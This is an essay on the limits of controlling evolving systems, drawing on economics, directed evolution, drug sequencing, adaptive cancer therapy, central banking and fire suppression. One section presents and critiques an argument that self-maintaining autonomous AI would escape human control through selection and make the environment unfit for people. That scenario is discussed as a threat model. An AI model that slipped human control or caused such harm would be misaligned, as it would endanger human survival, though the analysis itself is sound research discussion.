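Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, follows the rule

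U = 6 − 0.5·(π − πₑ),

where π is inflation and πₑ is the inflation that people expect. In past years everybody expected 2 per cent. A statistician who studies those years correctly finds that each extra point of inflation went with half a point less unemployment. The government therefore raises inflation to 6 per cent, and unemployment falls from 6 to 4 per cent.

After a while, workers and firms expect 6 per cent inflation and set wages and prices accordingly. Unemployment returns to 6 per cent, but inflation stays high. To bring unemployment down to 4 per cent again, the government would have to raise inflation to 10 per cent, and later to 14. The statistician was right about the past, but the relationship she found held only while people expected 2 per cent inflation.

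Lucas's remedy was to model how people decide and form expectations, and to compare lasting policies instead of single actions. In this example, unemployment is 6 per cent under any steady rate of inflation that people have come to expect. The government can't use inflation to control unemployment permanently, but it may be able to control inflation itself. A controller should therefore ask what she will be able to control once the system has adapted to her policy.

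The speed of adaptation matters too. If expectations take five years to adjust, a claim about the next two years may be true while a claim about the next ten is false. Workers can respond as soon as the government announces a policy, but bacteria can't anticipate a treatment. A resistant strain becomes common only as the drug kills its competitors, which sometimes gives doctors time to change the treatment. Goldenfeld and Woese warn that the evolutionary response to biological interventions emerges rapidly, so a doctor needs to know how much time she has in each case.

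### The limits-to-control argument

Several writers on AI argue that selection would eventually defeat any attempt to control self-sustaining machines. Forrest Landry, who works on systems theory and philosophy, devised the argument, and Remmelt Ellen and Will Petillo have helped develop and explain it. It concerns what they call fully autonomous AI, a collection of artificial parts that keeps learning new functions and maintains itself without people or other living things. Nobody has built such a system.

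1. The parts of such a system vary, because it keeps learning, repairing itself and making new parts.
2. The parts affect their surroundings in ways that nobody intended, and the system doesn't keep track of all these effects.
3. Some effects help the parts that cause them to last longer or to be copied more often. Those parts accumulate. This requires no plan or motive, just as no dinosaur planned to turn its bristles into feathers.
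4. Machines and people need different conditions. Making and running machine parts may involve extreme temperatures, toxic chemicals and very little oxygen or water. Effects that suit the machines therefore tend to move the environment away from what people need.
5. To prevent this, a controller would have to detect the harmful effects, model them and correct them in time. The effects are too many and too varied for any controller to do so.
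6. The machines will therefore eventually make the environment unfit for people, whatever goals their designers gave them.

In *Limits to Control*, Ellen uses a loose definition of control from Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey: A controls B if A can influence B to bring about the states A desires. Ellen adds that controlling fully autonomous AI requires tracking effects internally and then correcting them externally. For this argument, safety means only that conditions stay within the range in which humans can survive. The argument therefore doesn't assume that control requires obedience or perfect prediction.

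The same list of definitions uses "long term" to mean for ever in theory and hundreds of years in practice. As the arithmetic of lasting control showed, even a very small constant risk makes failure certain over unlimited time, and this would be true of many things besides AI. But over 300 years, a risk of one in a million per year gives a total of only about 0.03 per cent. Someone who claims that control will fail within centuries therefore has to show how large the risk is.

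The fifth step contains an inequality in which the control people need exceeds the control they can have. Nobody has measured either side. Ashby's law of requisite variety can yield such an inequality only after someone has counted the disturbances and the responses. *Limits to Control* describes a field of research that aims to discover and verify fundamental limits, and lists impossibility theorems among the intended results.

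A small model shows why the numbers matter. Suppose that a harmful type of part makes copies of itself 10 per cent faster than the other parts, and inspectors remove a fraction q of these copies in every round. While the harmful type is rare, its share changes in each round by a factor of

1.1 × (1 − q).

If the inspectors remove 20 per cent, the factor is 0.88 and the type dwindles. If they remove 5 per cent, the factor is 1.045 and its share doubles about every 16 rounds. The type declines only if they remove more than about 9 per cent. Selection favours the harmful type in both cases, so selection alone doesn't determine whether it spreads.

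The model leaves out an effect that works against the inspectors. The copies they miss are the ones that remain, so the harmful type may become harder to detect and q may fall. This supports Landry's side of the argument. But the inspectors may also learn to recognise more types, in which case q rises. We would again have to measure both changes to know which is faster.

### Error correction and cancer

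Engineers can prevent variation effectively by having a machine keep several copies of a piece of code and follow the majority. With three copies, the machine goes wrong only when at least two of them do. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 100,000. Each additional pair of copies takes the same resources but makes errors many times rarer, so a designer could make accidental changes to the code extremely rare.

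Ellen has two answers to this. First, a correct copy of the code doesn't guarantee that the machine's effects on the world are harmless. Selection acts on those effects, and there is no master copy of "harmless effects" to compare them with. Second, fully autonomous AI by definition keeps learning new functions, so its behaviour changes even when the machine copies everything perfectly. Both answers are good, but they limit the argument, because a machine that repaired itself from a fixed design and learned nothing new would fall outside the definition.

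Cancer is a closer comparison, because an animal's body also consists of parts that maintain themselves, vary and multiply. A cell that divides when it shouldn't will leave more descendants than its neighbours, at least until the cancer kills the animal. If every cell carried the same risk, large animals would get far more cancer than small ones.

In the 1970s, the epidemiologist Richard Peto noticed that large, long-lived animals apparently don't get cancer more often than small, short-lived ones. A human has roughly a thousand times as many cells as a mouse and lives about 30 times as long. Suppose a mouse had only a 1 per cent chance of getting cancer in its lifetime. If human cells had the same risk per cell per year, a human's chance of avoiding cancer would be 0.99³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero. Since many people never get cancer, human cells must be much better protected than mouse cells.

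Elephants show one way this can happen. They have about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or die, whereas humans have one. Biologists still dispute how well Peto's pattern holds. Some recent comparisons found that cancer does become more common in larger species, but by much less than the number of cells would suggest. So the ability to control the parts increased along with their number. This is a counterexample to the claim that growing systems of varying parts must outgrow the control over them.

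But it is a counterexample only over one lifetime. An elephant only has to suppress cancer for several decades, and some elephants die of it. The species lasts because each calf starts over from a single cell.

Ellen's reply to comparisons with living things describes a larger difference, in what evolution selects for. Children mostly don't harm the people around them because ancestors who did fared worse. A machine that harmed people would not be disadvantaged in proportion. Similarly, elephants evolved defences against cancer because animals without them left fewer offspring, but nothing similar would favour machines that preserve human life once they no longer depended on people. Ellen adds that the harm a child does is local, while self-sustaining machines could do harm all over the planet. Humanity could not learn from losses on that scale in the way that elephants evolved defences through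 the deaths of a great many animals.

Critics answer that designers could deliberately provide what evolution has not. They also note that people depend on incentives less than the argument suggests. Many Hindus in India, for example, have declined to eat cattle for centuries, although the meat would feed them. Ellen objects that such analogies leave out what makes self-sustaining machines different. In particular, she argues that even if most of the machines held back, it would be enough for some to stay on Earth and multiply. This objection is serious, but it again depends on quantities, such as how many machines would fail to hold back, and on whether the rest could stop them.

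The argument therefore gives a reason for concern without proving that control is impossible. Ellen also argues that practical impossibility would be enough to justify restricting AI development. She may be right, since a person deciding whether to build something dangerous doesn't need a proof first. But this is a judgment about risk, and to make it well she would still need at least rough estimates of both sides of the inequality.

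### Noticing, revising and reversing

If the rules and the possible disturbances can both change, a controller can promise to remain able to correct her mistakes instead of promising a particular outcome. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, argued for this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He began with a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

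The motor car was one of his examples. When a British commission examined it in the early twentieth century, the most pressing problem seemed to be the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. Nobody could have foreseen enough of the later consequences to justify strict controls. By the time those consequences were obvious, people had built towns and jobs around the car.

Collingridge recommended dealing with the dilemma by choosing options whose faults people can discover early and correct easily, and by keeping other options open, since he didn't think better forecasting would solve it. Control in this sense is a continuing ability to notice that something has gone wrong, revise the policy and, where possible, reverse it. A hospital might claim that for the next ten years it will detect any new kind of resistance within a month, be able to change its standard treatment within a week,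 and always have one effective drug in reserve.

The claim doesn't list the forms resistance might take, so it avoids much of Kauffman's difficulty. It still has content, because the hospital can fail to meet it. An inspector could test it by sending the laboratory a sample with an unusual form of resistance and measuring how long the staff take to notice. The delays also have to be short compared with the time errors take to grow, as they did for the cleaner and her mould.

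Keeping a decision reversible can cost money. For example, one method of treating water might save a town 10 million pounds a year but cost 100 million to abandon, while another saves 8 million a year and costs only 5 million to abandon. Over ten years, the first is better if the town never has to abandon it. If the chance of having to abandon whichever method it chose at the end of that time is more than about 21 per cent, the second is better on average. Collingridge was concerned with decisions for which nobody knows this chance. Even then, the town can compare the costs of abandoning each method without listing the reasons it might have to.

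Some changes can't be reversed, however much is spent. A hospital can stop using a drug, but the bacteria may keep their resistance to it. The hospital has then reversed only its own policy, and it needs another drug. Similarly, if Landry's machines would be impossible to correct once they could maintain themselves, a follower of Collingridge would try to keep control by preventing them from reaching that point.

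A less obvious problem is that the standard of success may shift with the system. People who may revise a policy will sometimes have to revise its goal as well, as doctors did when ventilators changed what it meant for a patient to be alive. But the same freedom lets them hide a failure. Suppose a hospital starts with a limit of one resistant infection in a hundred. Each year the staff find that resistance has become a little more common everywhere, and they raise the limit by a fifth. After ten years, the hospital may have met its target every year even though the limit has risen to more than six in a hundred.

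The hospital can make this drift visible by publishing its results against both the original limit and the current one. It still has to decide which limit to use, because the original may have become impossible to meet for reasons outside the hospital, or the laboratory may now find infections that it used to miss. Someone has to judge whether the staff changed the standard because they had learned something or because they were failing to meet it. People who have themselves got used to more infections may not notice the difference.

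## Attempts to steer evolving systems

People try to steer evolving systems in laboratories, hospitals and central banks. Their results show which of the looser control claims anyone has met in practice. Steering is easiest when the controller decides what reproduces.

### Breeding molecules

In directed evolution, molecules can't multiply without the chemist, so a variant she rejects leaves no descendants. Frances Arnold used the method in the early 1990s on subtilisin, an enzyme that breaks down proteins in water. She wanted it to work in the solvent dimethylformamide, where it normally works badly. In the third generation she found a variant 256 times as active in the solvent as the original. It had ten mutations, and nobody could have worked out their combined effect in advance.

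The column in Quanta Magazine sums up the steering of evolution as "Control = prediction + engineering". Arnold had to predict only that some mutants would be better and that her test would pick them out, which is less than this formula suggests. If one variant in a thousand is an improvement, a chemist who tests 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one. Testing more variants raises this chance, but only if a single round of mutation can produce an improvement.

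A chemist's test can also mislead her. Chemists who use directed evolution say that you get what you screen for. If a chemist tests her enzyme variants on a convenient dye instead of the substance she cares about, she may breed an enzyme that is excellent at breaking down the dye but not that substance.

Directed evolution brings a molecule to a goal but doesn't keep it there. The chemist can store the winning gene in a freezer, where it doesn't evolve, but it can evolve again once she puts it into living bacteria to make the enzyme in bulk. Suppose making the enzyme slows the bacteria down, so that mutants that have stopped making it leave 20 per cent more descendants in each generation. If one bacterium in a million is initially such a mutant, the mutants will make up half the population after about 76 generations. A manufacturer can therefore rely on the strain for a while, but then has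 to start again from the frozen gene.

### Choosing the order of drugs

A doctor can influence which bacteria reproduce in a patient only indirectly, by choosing which drug they face. *Resistance-resistant antibacterial treatment strategies* describes how resistance to one drug can make bacteria more vulnerable to another, an effect called collateral sensitivity. A doctor could then use the second drug against bacteria that survive the first. But resistance to one drug can also protect bacteria against another, so she has to choose the order carefully.

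*Steering Evolution with Sequential Therapy* (Nichol, Jeavons and colleagues, 2015) uses a mathematical model to study the order in which drugs are given. Each drug has a fitness landscape, which describes how well each type of bacterium grows in the presence of that drug. In the model, a population moves at random to a type that differs by one mutation and grows better, until no such type exists. An invented example with two possible mutations shows why the order matters.

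| Mutations | Growth under drug A | Growth under drug B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| First only | 3 | 2 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 4 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |

Suppose that the chance of each step is proportional to the growth it adds. If the doctor gives drug B to bacteria without mutations, the first mutation would raise their growth rate by 1 and the second would raise it by 3. They therefore have a 75 per cent chance of acquiring the second mutation and becoming highly resistant to B. If she gives drug A first, they can improve only by acquiring the first mutation. When she then switches to B, they grow at rate 2, and either losing the first mutation or gaining the second would reduce this to 1. They are therefore stuck, and their chance of becoming highly resistant to B falls from 75 per cent to zero.

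Nichol and colleagues applied their model to laboratory measurements of *E. coli* under 15 antibiotics. They found some sequences that prevented resistance to the final drug, but about 70 per cent of the sequences of two to four drugs made that resistance more likely. In the model, alternating drugs without such measurements is more likely to do harm than good.

The growth measurements were real, but the evolution happened only in a model where the whole population changes by one mutation at a time. A real infection may contain billions of bacteria of several types. In the example, a few bacteria with only the second mutation might survive drug A and take over as soon as the doctor switched to B. An unmeasured third mutation could also let bacteria survive the treatment.

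Laboratory experiments offer some support for the general idea. *Sequential Phage Delivery Can Outperform Cocktails by Delaying Cross-Resistance Evolution* describes one in which researchers exposed bacteria to two phages (viruses that infect bacteria), either together or one after the other, and measured the density of the bacteria daily for two weeks. Giving the phages in sequence could delay or limit resistance to both. The researchers say it remains unclear how general or predictable this effect is.

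Results like these may help one patient without helping a whole hospital. *Sequential antibiotic therapy in the laboratory and in the patient* distinguishes between two strategies. Doctors can alternate drugs within a single patient to stop resistance from evolving there, or a hospital can change its default drug from time to time to stop resistance from spreading between patients. Under the second strategy, each patient ideally receives only one drug. The hospital with a ten-year limit on resistant infections would have to consider both, because a patient can arrive with bacteria that became resistant elsewhere.

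### Following a chosen path

Some physicists and biologists want to control the path a population takes as well as its destination. Shamreen Iram and colleagues (2021) adapted counterdiabatic driving, a technique from quantum physics. If a doctor raises a dose slowly, the mix of types in a population keeps up with the mix that each dose favours, but it lags behind if she raises the dose quickly. Counterdiabatic driving makes an extra change to the conditions, calculated to cancel the lag.

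Suppose the share of some type that conditions favour rises by one percentage point a day, and each day the population closes a tenth of the gap between its actual share and the favoured one. The actual share will settle about ten points behind. A controller who wants it to follow the original schedule has to apply conditions that favour a share ten points higher than the one she wants that day. She has to know how fast the population responds and be able to create those conditions.

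Iram and colleagues tested the method in simulations, including one based on measured growth rates of 16 types of malaria parasite. Quanta Magazine gives the example of driving parasites towards strains that doctors can treat more easily, but nobody has yet done this in a patient.

*Steering and controlling evolution* (2023), a review of the field by Michael Lässig, Ville Mustonen and Armita Nourmohammad, links the success of pre-emptive control to how predictable evolution is. Pre-emptive control means acting before the population has changed, as a doctor does when she plans a sequence of drugs. Arnold could wait to see which variants appeared, but a doctor may not be able to, because her patient could die in the meantime.

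### Keeping some of the tumour alive

Doctors usually treat advanced cancer with the highest drug dose the patient can tolerate, for as long as it works. If some cells are already resistant, this kills the sensitive cells that compete with them, so the resistant cells can multiply freely. In adaptive therapy, the doctor stops the drug while many sensitive cells are still alive. These cells grow back and limit the growth of the resistant ones, and the doctor restarts the drug when the tumour has returned to its original size.

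In *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017) tried this on men whose prostate cancer had spread and no longer responded to standard hormone treatment. They used abiraterone, a drug that blocks an enzyme that makes testosterone, and estimated the amount of cancer from PSA, a protein in the blood. They stopped the drug when PSA had fallen to half its starting level and restarted it when PSA returned to the starting level. The cycles lasted from three months to more than a year, so no fixed timetable would have suited all the patients.

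The first report covered 11 men, who had received an average of 47 per cent of the standard dose. The cancer had progressed on scans in one of them, and in 14 of the 16 men in a comparison group on continuous treatment. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022) followed a larger group for longer in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*.

| | Adaptive therapy | Continuous treatment |
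|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 16 |
| Median time to progression | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Still alive | 7 | 0 |
| Still without progression | 4, after 53 to 70 months | 0 |

The men on adaptive therapy spent 46 per cent of their time off the drug. An earlier analysis estimated that the therapy saved about 70,000 dollars per patient per year.

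### How sensitive cells hold back resistant ones

Zhang and colleagues used a model of competition from ecology. Write S for the number of sensitive cells and R for the number of resistant ones. In the simplified version of 2022, the resistant cells change at the rate

dR/dt = c · R · (1 − (R + αS)/10,000),

where c is their fastest growth rate and 10,000 is an arbitrary upper limit on the size of the tumour. The number α measures how strongly a sensitive cell competes with a resistant one. At α = 6, each sensitive cell slows the growth of the resistant cells as much as six more resistant cells would.

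The number of resistant cells, R, falls when R + αS is greater than 10,000, where S is the number of sensitive cells. While resistant cells are rare, S must therefore be greater than about 10,000/α. Before the trial, Zhang and colleagues assumed that α was about 2, which put the threshold at about 5,000 sensitive cells. After fitting the model to the patients' PSA, they estimated α at about 6, which lowers the threshold to about 1,700.

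In the model, the drug cuts the number of sensitive cells (S) the tumour can support to 1,000. If treatment lasts long enough for S to fall to that level, the bracket in the equation is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the resistant cells grow at 40 per cent of their fastest rate. If the doctor stops the drug and S recovers to 5,000, the bracket is 1 − 3 = −2, and the resistant cells shrink at twice their fastest growth rate. When Zhang and colleagues simulated ideal treatment with α = 6, the resistant cells almost disappeared after three or four cycles.

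Most patients' cancer still progressed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors treated the patients for too long in each cycle. The protocol required scans to confirm a response before treatment could pause, but scans took place only every three months. Some men therefore stayed on the drug for weeks or months after they should have stopped, while their PSA fell below 10 per cent of its starting level. In the simulations, stopping late did much more damage than restarting late.

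This explanation is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues derived it from the same patients whose outcomes it is meant to explain. They also never counted the resistant cells. PSA reflects the total amount of cancer, so a tumour with 5 per cent resistant cells and one with 60 per cent could give the same reading. A new trial in which doctors stop the drug promptly would test the explanation.

### What the prostate trial leaves open

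The researchers did not assign the men to treatments at random. They found the comparison group in the same cancer centre's records of men who had received standard treatment. People who choose an experimental treatment may differ from those who don't in their health, their income or how closely they follow medical advice. The two groups had similar PSA levels and tumour grades at the start, but with only 16 or 17 men in each, important differences could easily go unnoticed.

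The researchers also measured progression slightly differently in the two groups. If scans showed that the cancer had progressed during a break, the patient could restart the drug and, if it worked, return to the cycles. He left the trial only if the cancer progressed while he was taking the drug. This makes sense if the aim is to find out when the drug stops working, but men on continuous treatment had no breaks and so no second chance. Comparing survival avoids this problem, but the groups were still not randomised.

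Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, criticised the trial's first report for its comparisons with earlier patients and for omitting details about the trial's own patients. He concluded that patients should stay on continuous treatment until a good randomised trial showed that adaptive therapy was better. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) replied in *Response to Mistry*, but the trial's later follow-up still has no randomised comparison.

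Earlier trials randomised men to intermittent or continuous hormone treatment. *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer* reports little or no difference between the two in how the cancer developed. In one of these trials, every patient first had eight months of continuous treatment, which Zhang and colleagues argue would have killed nearly all the sensitive cells, leaving too few to hold back the resistant ones. If they are right, the timing of the breaks matters more than simply having them.

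A randomised trial called ANZadapt should give a better answer. It mainly aims to find out whether adaptive treatment delays treatment failure, according to Onderzoek met Mensen's *Phase II randomised controlled trial of patient-specific adaptive versus continuous Abiraterone* (2022). Icon Cancer Centre's *ANZadapt* gives a planned size of 168 patients. In August 2026, ANZUP's *ANZadapt* listed the trial as in follow-up and reported no results. A similar trial in ovarian cancer was still enrolling patients in February 2026, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Adaptive ChemoTherapy for Ovarian Cancer*.

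### When adaptive therapy fails

Even if adaptive therapy works for prostate cancer, it may not work for other tumours. Pressley, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer*, tested it on mice with lung tumours. Untreated mice survived for 52 days on average and mice on adaptive therapy for 127, but those on continuous treatment survived for 221. Three of the researchers had also worked on the prostate trial, and they had expected the opposite result.

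They found a likely reason in the five untreated mice. If cells compete for space and food, a tumour's growth should slow as it gets larger, but in four of the mice a model of steady exponential growth fitted the data better. If the cells weren't competing, α would be close to zero, and keeping sensitive cells alive would only make the tumour bigger. The researchers also modelled resistance as a trait that cells can gradually strengthen during treatment. In that case, there may be no separate group of sensitive cells to preserve. When they simulated other adaptive schedules for the mice, none did better than continuous treatment.

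*Adaptive therapy and its challenges* (Wu, Strobl and Scott, 2026) lists the conditions under which adaptive therapy should work. Some cells must already be resistant, and the highest tolerable dose must be unable to eliminate them. Sensitive and resistant cells must compete. The drug must not make sensitive cells tolerant of it, unless they quickly lose this tolerance during a break in treatment.

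Wu, Strobl and Scott suggest checking these conditions during treatment by measuring tumour DNA in the blood, as this can show which types of cell are becoming more common. Two trials in melanoma, a skin cancer, are using this method. IMPROVE, a bowel cancer trial published in 2025, indicated that breaks in treatment can extend survival and reduce side effects. Its DNA results, which should show how the breaks affected the tumours' evolution, have yet to appear.

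### Nudging a population of agents

In *Evolution Management in a Complex Adaptive System*, Smith and Johnson use a mathematical model to study how a manager could keep a population out of danger without directing each member or shutting everything down. They call this "soft" control.

The model is based on the economist Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem, in which people decide each week whether to visit a bar that may be too crowded. Suppose each person remembers only whether the bar was crowded in each of the last two weeks. There are four possible histories, and a strategy specifies whether to go or stay home after each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies. Each person receives two strategies at random and uses whichever would have worked better recently. Coin tosses settle ties, so the same population can behave differently each time the model runs.

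The manager tracks a running total of everybody's choices and wants to keep it from getting too high. She calculates how likely each value is at each future step, rather than predicting an exact path. This gives her a corridor through which the total will probably move. The method works because the population's behaviour depends only on a limited stretch of the past. If people judge their strategies by the last ten weeks, there are 2¹², or 4,096, relevant histories. Each can lead to only two others, so a computer can work through them easily.

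If the corridor leads into danger, the manager changes a small part of the population. People with two different strategies can switch between them, which makes their effect hard to predict, so she adds a group in which many people hold the same strategy twice. Their choices push the total in a consistent direction, and this push must be much larger than the random variation in their behaviour. She needs to know how many people hold each pair of strategies, but not who they are.

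In the run that Smith and Johnson show, a small change of this kind moved the corridor away from the dangerous values. They don't report how often the method succeeds. They suggest uses in aircraft wings, epilepsy, cancer and financial markets, but test none of them.

The population adapts, but it doesn't evolve in the sense of changing its rules or possible states. Everybody keeps the same two strategies and only chooses between them. If people started to remember three weeks instead of two, there would be eight histories and 2⁸ = 256 possible strategies, and the manager's calculation would be wrong until she noticed the change. The model shows that a controller can steer a complicated population using its probable paths, but not that she can do so while the strategies themselves are changing.

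### Keeping inflation near 2 per cent

Central banks try to steer a real population whose members change their strategies. The British government adopted an inflation target in 1992 and let the Bank of England set interest rates from 1997. Since December 2003 the target has been a 2 per cent annual rise in consumer prices. If inflation is more than one percentage point from the target, the Bank's governor has to write a public letter explaining why. The range from 1 to 3 per cent is a convenient goal set, although the government doesn't treat every rate within it as equally good.

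No governor had to write a letter for almost ten years after 1997, but the later record is worse. According to the Office for National Statistics, average inflation was between 1 and 3 per cent in 13 of the 21 years from 2004 to 2024. It was above 3 per cent in 2008, 2010, 2011, 2022 and 2023, and below 1 per cent in 2015, 2016 and 2020.

The largest miss began in August 2021, when inflation rose above 3 per cent. It stayed above 3 per cent for 32 months, through March 2024, and reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 drove up energy prices, but inflation had already reached 5.5 per cent in January. The Bank raised its interest rate from 0.1 per cent in December 2021 to 5.25 per cent in August 2023.

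A change in interest rates can take up to about two years to have its full effect. The Bank therefore has to forecast inflation roughly that far ahead, whereas the experimenters with the magnetic ribbon had to look only one oscillation ahead. By the time a surprise shows up in the inflation figures, the Bank can no longer prevent the first months of a miss. So it can more plausibly claim to be able to bring inflation back within the limits than to keep it there.

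It is hard to tell how much credit the Bank deserves in either case. Inflation would probably have fallen somewhat after 2022 even if the Bank had done nothing, because energy prices fell. In the quiet decade after 1997, a worse central bank might have had a good record too.

A good controller can also look useless in a statistical analysis. Suppose a thermostat keeps a house at exactly 20 °C all winter. The boiler burns more fuel on cold days, but the indoor temperature never changes. A statistician who compares fuel use with indoor temperature will find no correlation, and might conclude that the boiler has no effect. For the same reason, a central bank's interest rates would appear to have no effect on inflation if the bank offset every disturbance perfectly.

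The economists Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan tried to address this by comparing seven wealthy countries that adopted inflation targets in the 1990s with thirteen that didn't. Inflation became lower and steadier in both groups. It improved more in the countries with targets, but they had started with worse inflation and so had more room to improve. After allowing for this, Ball and Sheridan found no clear benefit from having a target. The countries without targets also had central banks, so the comparison tests the effect of announcing a target, not whether interest rates affect inflation. Economists also can't simply use older data to work out what would have happened without a target, because of the Lucas critique.

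### Fires that crews put out too well

A controller can also meet her target for years while making the system harder to control. The ecologists C. S. Holling and Gary Meffe argued in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management* (1996) that this is common in natural resource management. They said that suppressing a system's natural variation makes it less able to recover from a shock.

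In 1935 the United States Forest Service adopted a policy of putting out every fire by 10 a.m. the day after it was reported. In the ponderosa pine forests of the American West, small fires had often burned along the ground, consuming fallen needles and young trees but leaving most of the old trees alive. When crews put these fires out, the needles accumulated and the young trees grew tall enough to carry later fires into the tops of the old ones.

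A hypothetical example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a fire starts in a forest once every ten years on average, burns all the fuel on the ground, and kills the old trees only if more than 30 years' worth of fuel has built up. If nobody intervenes, there are ten fires per century. About 5 per cent of them follow a gap of more than 30 years, so about 0.5 fires per century are destructive. If crews put out nine fires in ten, only one fire per century burns freely, but it has a 74 per cent chance of being destructive. That makes about 0.74 destructive fires per century, almost 50 per cent more than if nobody had intervened.

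If crews could put out 99 fires in 100, there would be only about 0.1 destructive fires per century, and suppression would be a success. But putting out fires lets fuel build up, and fires with more fuel are harder to put out. This makes it difficult for crews to maintain such a high rate, especially in hot, windy weather, when fires are also most destructive.

Holling and Meffe also described how successful fire suppression changes people's behavior. An agency that is good at suppression starts to focus on doing it more efficiently and pays less attention to the forest. Meanwhile, people build houses nearby because the forest seems safe. This makes it harder to let small fires burn again, even when everyone agrees the old policy was a mistake.

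Holling and Meffe relied on case histories, which can't show how often suppression backfires. A thermostat suppresses variation in a house's temperature without making the house more fragile. Some forests naturally burn only once in a century or more, so suppressing fire for a few decades changes them much less than it changes ponderosa pine forests. The mice with lung tumours are another reason not to generalise, since the continuous treatment that suppressed their tumours most strongly also kept them alive longest. Before deciding to tolerate variation, a controller needs to know whether it is useful, as small fires are when they remove fuel.

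### The claims these cases support

The table fills in a control claim for each of the main cases. None of them has an entry for strict control.

| Case | Goal set | How reliably | For how long | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed evolution | a molecule that does a chosen job better | depends on how many variants the chemist tests | until she finds one | laboratory |
| Drug sequences | bacteria without high resistance to the last drug | depends on the drugs and their order | one sequence | model with measured growth rates |
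| Adaptive therapy | no progression while on the drug | about half of 17 patients | 33.5 months | small trial without randomisation |
| Soft control | a running total below a dangerous level | no rate reported | the period of the forecast | mathematical model |
| British inflation | yearly average of 1 to 3 per cent | 13 years in 21 | one year at a time | official statistics |
| Fire suppression | every fire out by the next morning | falls as fuel builds up | one fire at a time | history |

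People have therefore achieved control in the sense of reaching an approximate goal, with some probability, for a limited time. They have also done so without predicting the details, most clearly in directed evolution. Adaptive therapy is the most relevant case to Goldenfeld's question, because tumours evolve resistance to the drug that controls them. At least 4 of the 17 men went more than four years without progression, but the group was so small that this result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7 and 50 per cent.

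The reliability figures describe results that no one committed to in advance. For example, no one promised to keep half the patients free of progression for 33.5 months. The British government set its target in advance but did not say how often the Bank might miss it. No one fully listed the disturbances that the controller was supposed to withstand, either. Testing a complete control claim would require someone to specify every part of it first and then see whether it held.

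No case tested Collingridge's kind of control, in which the controller promises to notice and correct mistakes within a stated time. The monthly PSA tests came closest, but the doctors often acted on them late. Nor has anyone shown control that lasts indefinitely. The phage experiment ran for two weeks, and the longest time on the prostate trial was 70 months. According to Quanta Magazine, no reasonable scientist claims they can control molecular evolution for decades or centuries, except by breeding plants and animals. People have bred plants and animals for thousands of years, but they have often changed what they were breeding for.

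## Control in the ordinary sense

None of these attempts at steering met Kalman's strict definition of control. Yet people say that a teacher controls her class, a driver controls his car and a government controls a territory, although none of them can be certain of bringing about whatever state they choose. The ordinary sense of the word is weaker than Kalman's, and several writers have tried to specify how much weaker.

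### What a teacher, a driver and a government share

In all three cases, somebody wants a certain result, acts to get it, and would act differently if circumstances changed. The driver turns the wheel further if the car drifts, and the teacher moves two talkative pupils apart if a quiet word doesn't work. They also usually get the result they want. A teacher who tries everything and still can't make herself heard is not in control of the class, even though she is in charge of it.

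The cases also differ. Pupils, unlike a car, have aims of their own, and a teacher with good control relies on most of them to do as she asks. Saying that a government controls a valley mostly means that people there obey its orders rather than a rival's. The government may still fail to reduce crime there or get the roads mended.

Control of territory also comes in degrees. During the Vietnam War, American advisers graded hamlets from A to E by how securely the South Vietnamese government held them, and put those the Viet Cong controlled in a separate category, V.

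Specialists use the word "control" for different things. Chin and colleagues collect definitions from several fields. A military definition treats control as a kind of authority, which a general could keep for a while after his soldiers had stopped obeying him. A management definition treats it as a process by which managers ensure that their staff carry out a strategy. Psychologists distinguish the control people have from the control they believe they have. These definitions don't conflict, because they describe a right, an activity, an ability and a belief. Goldenfeld's question is about control as an ability.

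Scientists use the word in yet another sense when they compare patients who took a drug with a "control group" who did not. This sense is close to the word's origin. The sociologist James Beniger traced "control" to the medieval Latin *contrarotulare*, to compare something with the official rolls (the passage is copied in Whiki's *Beniger 1986*). A clerk who checked accounts against the rolls could find an error without being able to prevent the next one.

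"Control" has several related meanings. The one that covers the teacher, the driver and, more loosely, the government is the ability to get a wanted result by acting. The accounts below differ on how strong this ability must be and how it must work.

### Influence with a purpose

Beniger's *The Control Revolution* (1986) is a history of how industrial societies learned to manage railways, factories and markets that had become too fast for older methods. It defines control as "purposive influence toward a predetermined goal", according to Vasiliev in *Social formations in technology. Part 1. Control Revolution*. Beniger counted even slight influence of this kind as control.

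One way to measure influence is to compare the chance of an outcome with and without an act:

ΔP = P(outcome if she acts) − P(outcome if she doesn't).

If a very small ΔP were enough for control, people would control almost everything they try to influence. Suppose 5 per cent of the smokers in a town would give up this year anyway, and a health department poster raises this to 6 per cent. For a single smoker, the poster has a ΔP of 0.01. If that were enough, the health department would control whether he smokes, and so would a tobacco company whose advertisement lowers his chance of giving up by the same amount. Someone who recommends a film to a friend would control how she spends her evening.

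If the definition requires a larger ΔP, such as 0.5, a learner driver may not count as controlling her car. If she brakes at a red light, the car stops 99 times in 100. If she doesn't, her instructor uses his own brake pedal, and the car stops 98 times in 100. Her ΔP is only 0.01, although she is the one who stops the car when she brakes. One could calculate ΔP as if the instructor were not there, but then somebody has to decide which parts of the background to leave out.

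A large ΔP isn't enough for control either. A toddler who pushes a vase off a table raises its chance of breaking from almost zero to almost 100 per cent but can't choose where the pieces land, whereas the driver can choose to turn left or right. ΔP measures how much one act changes the probability of one outcome, while control seems to require some choice between outcomes, as in Dennett's definition.

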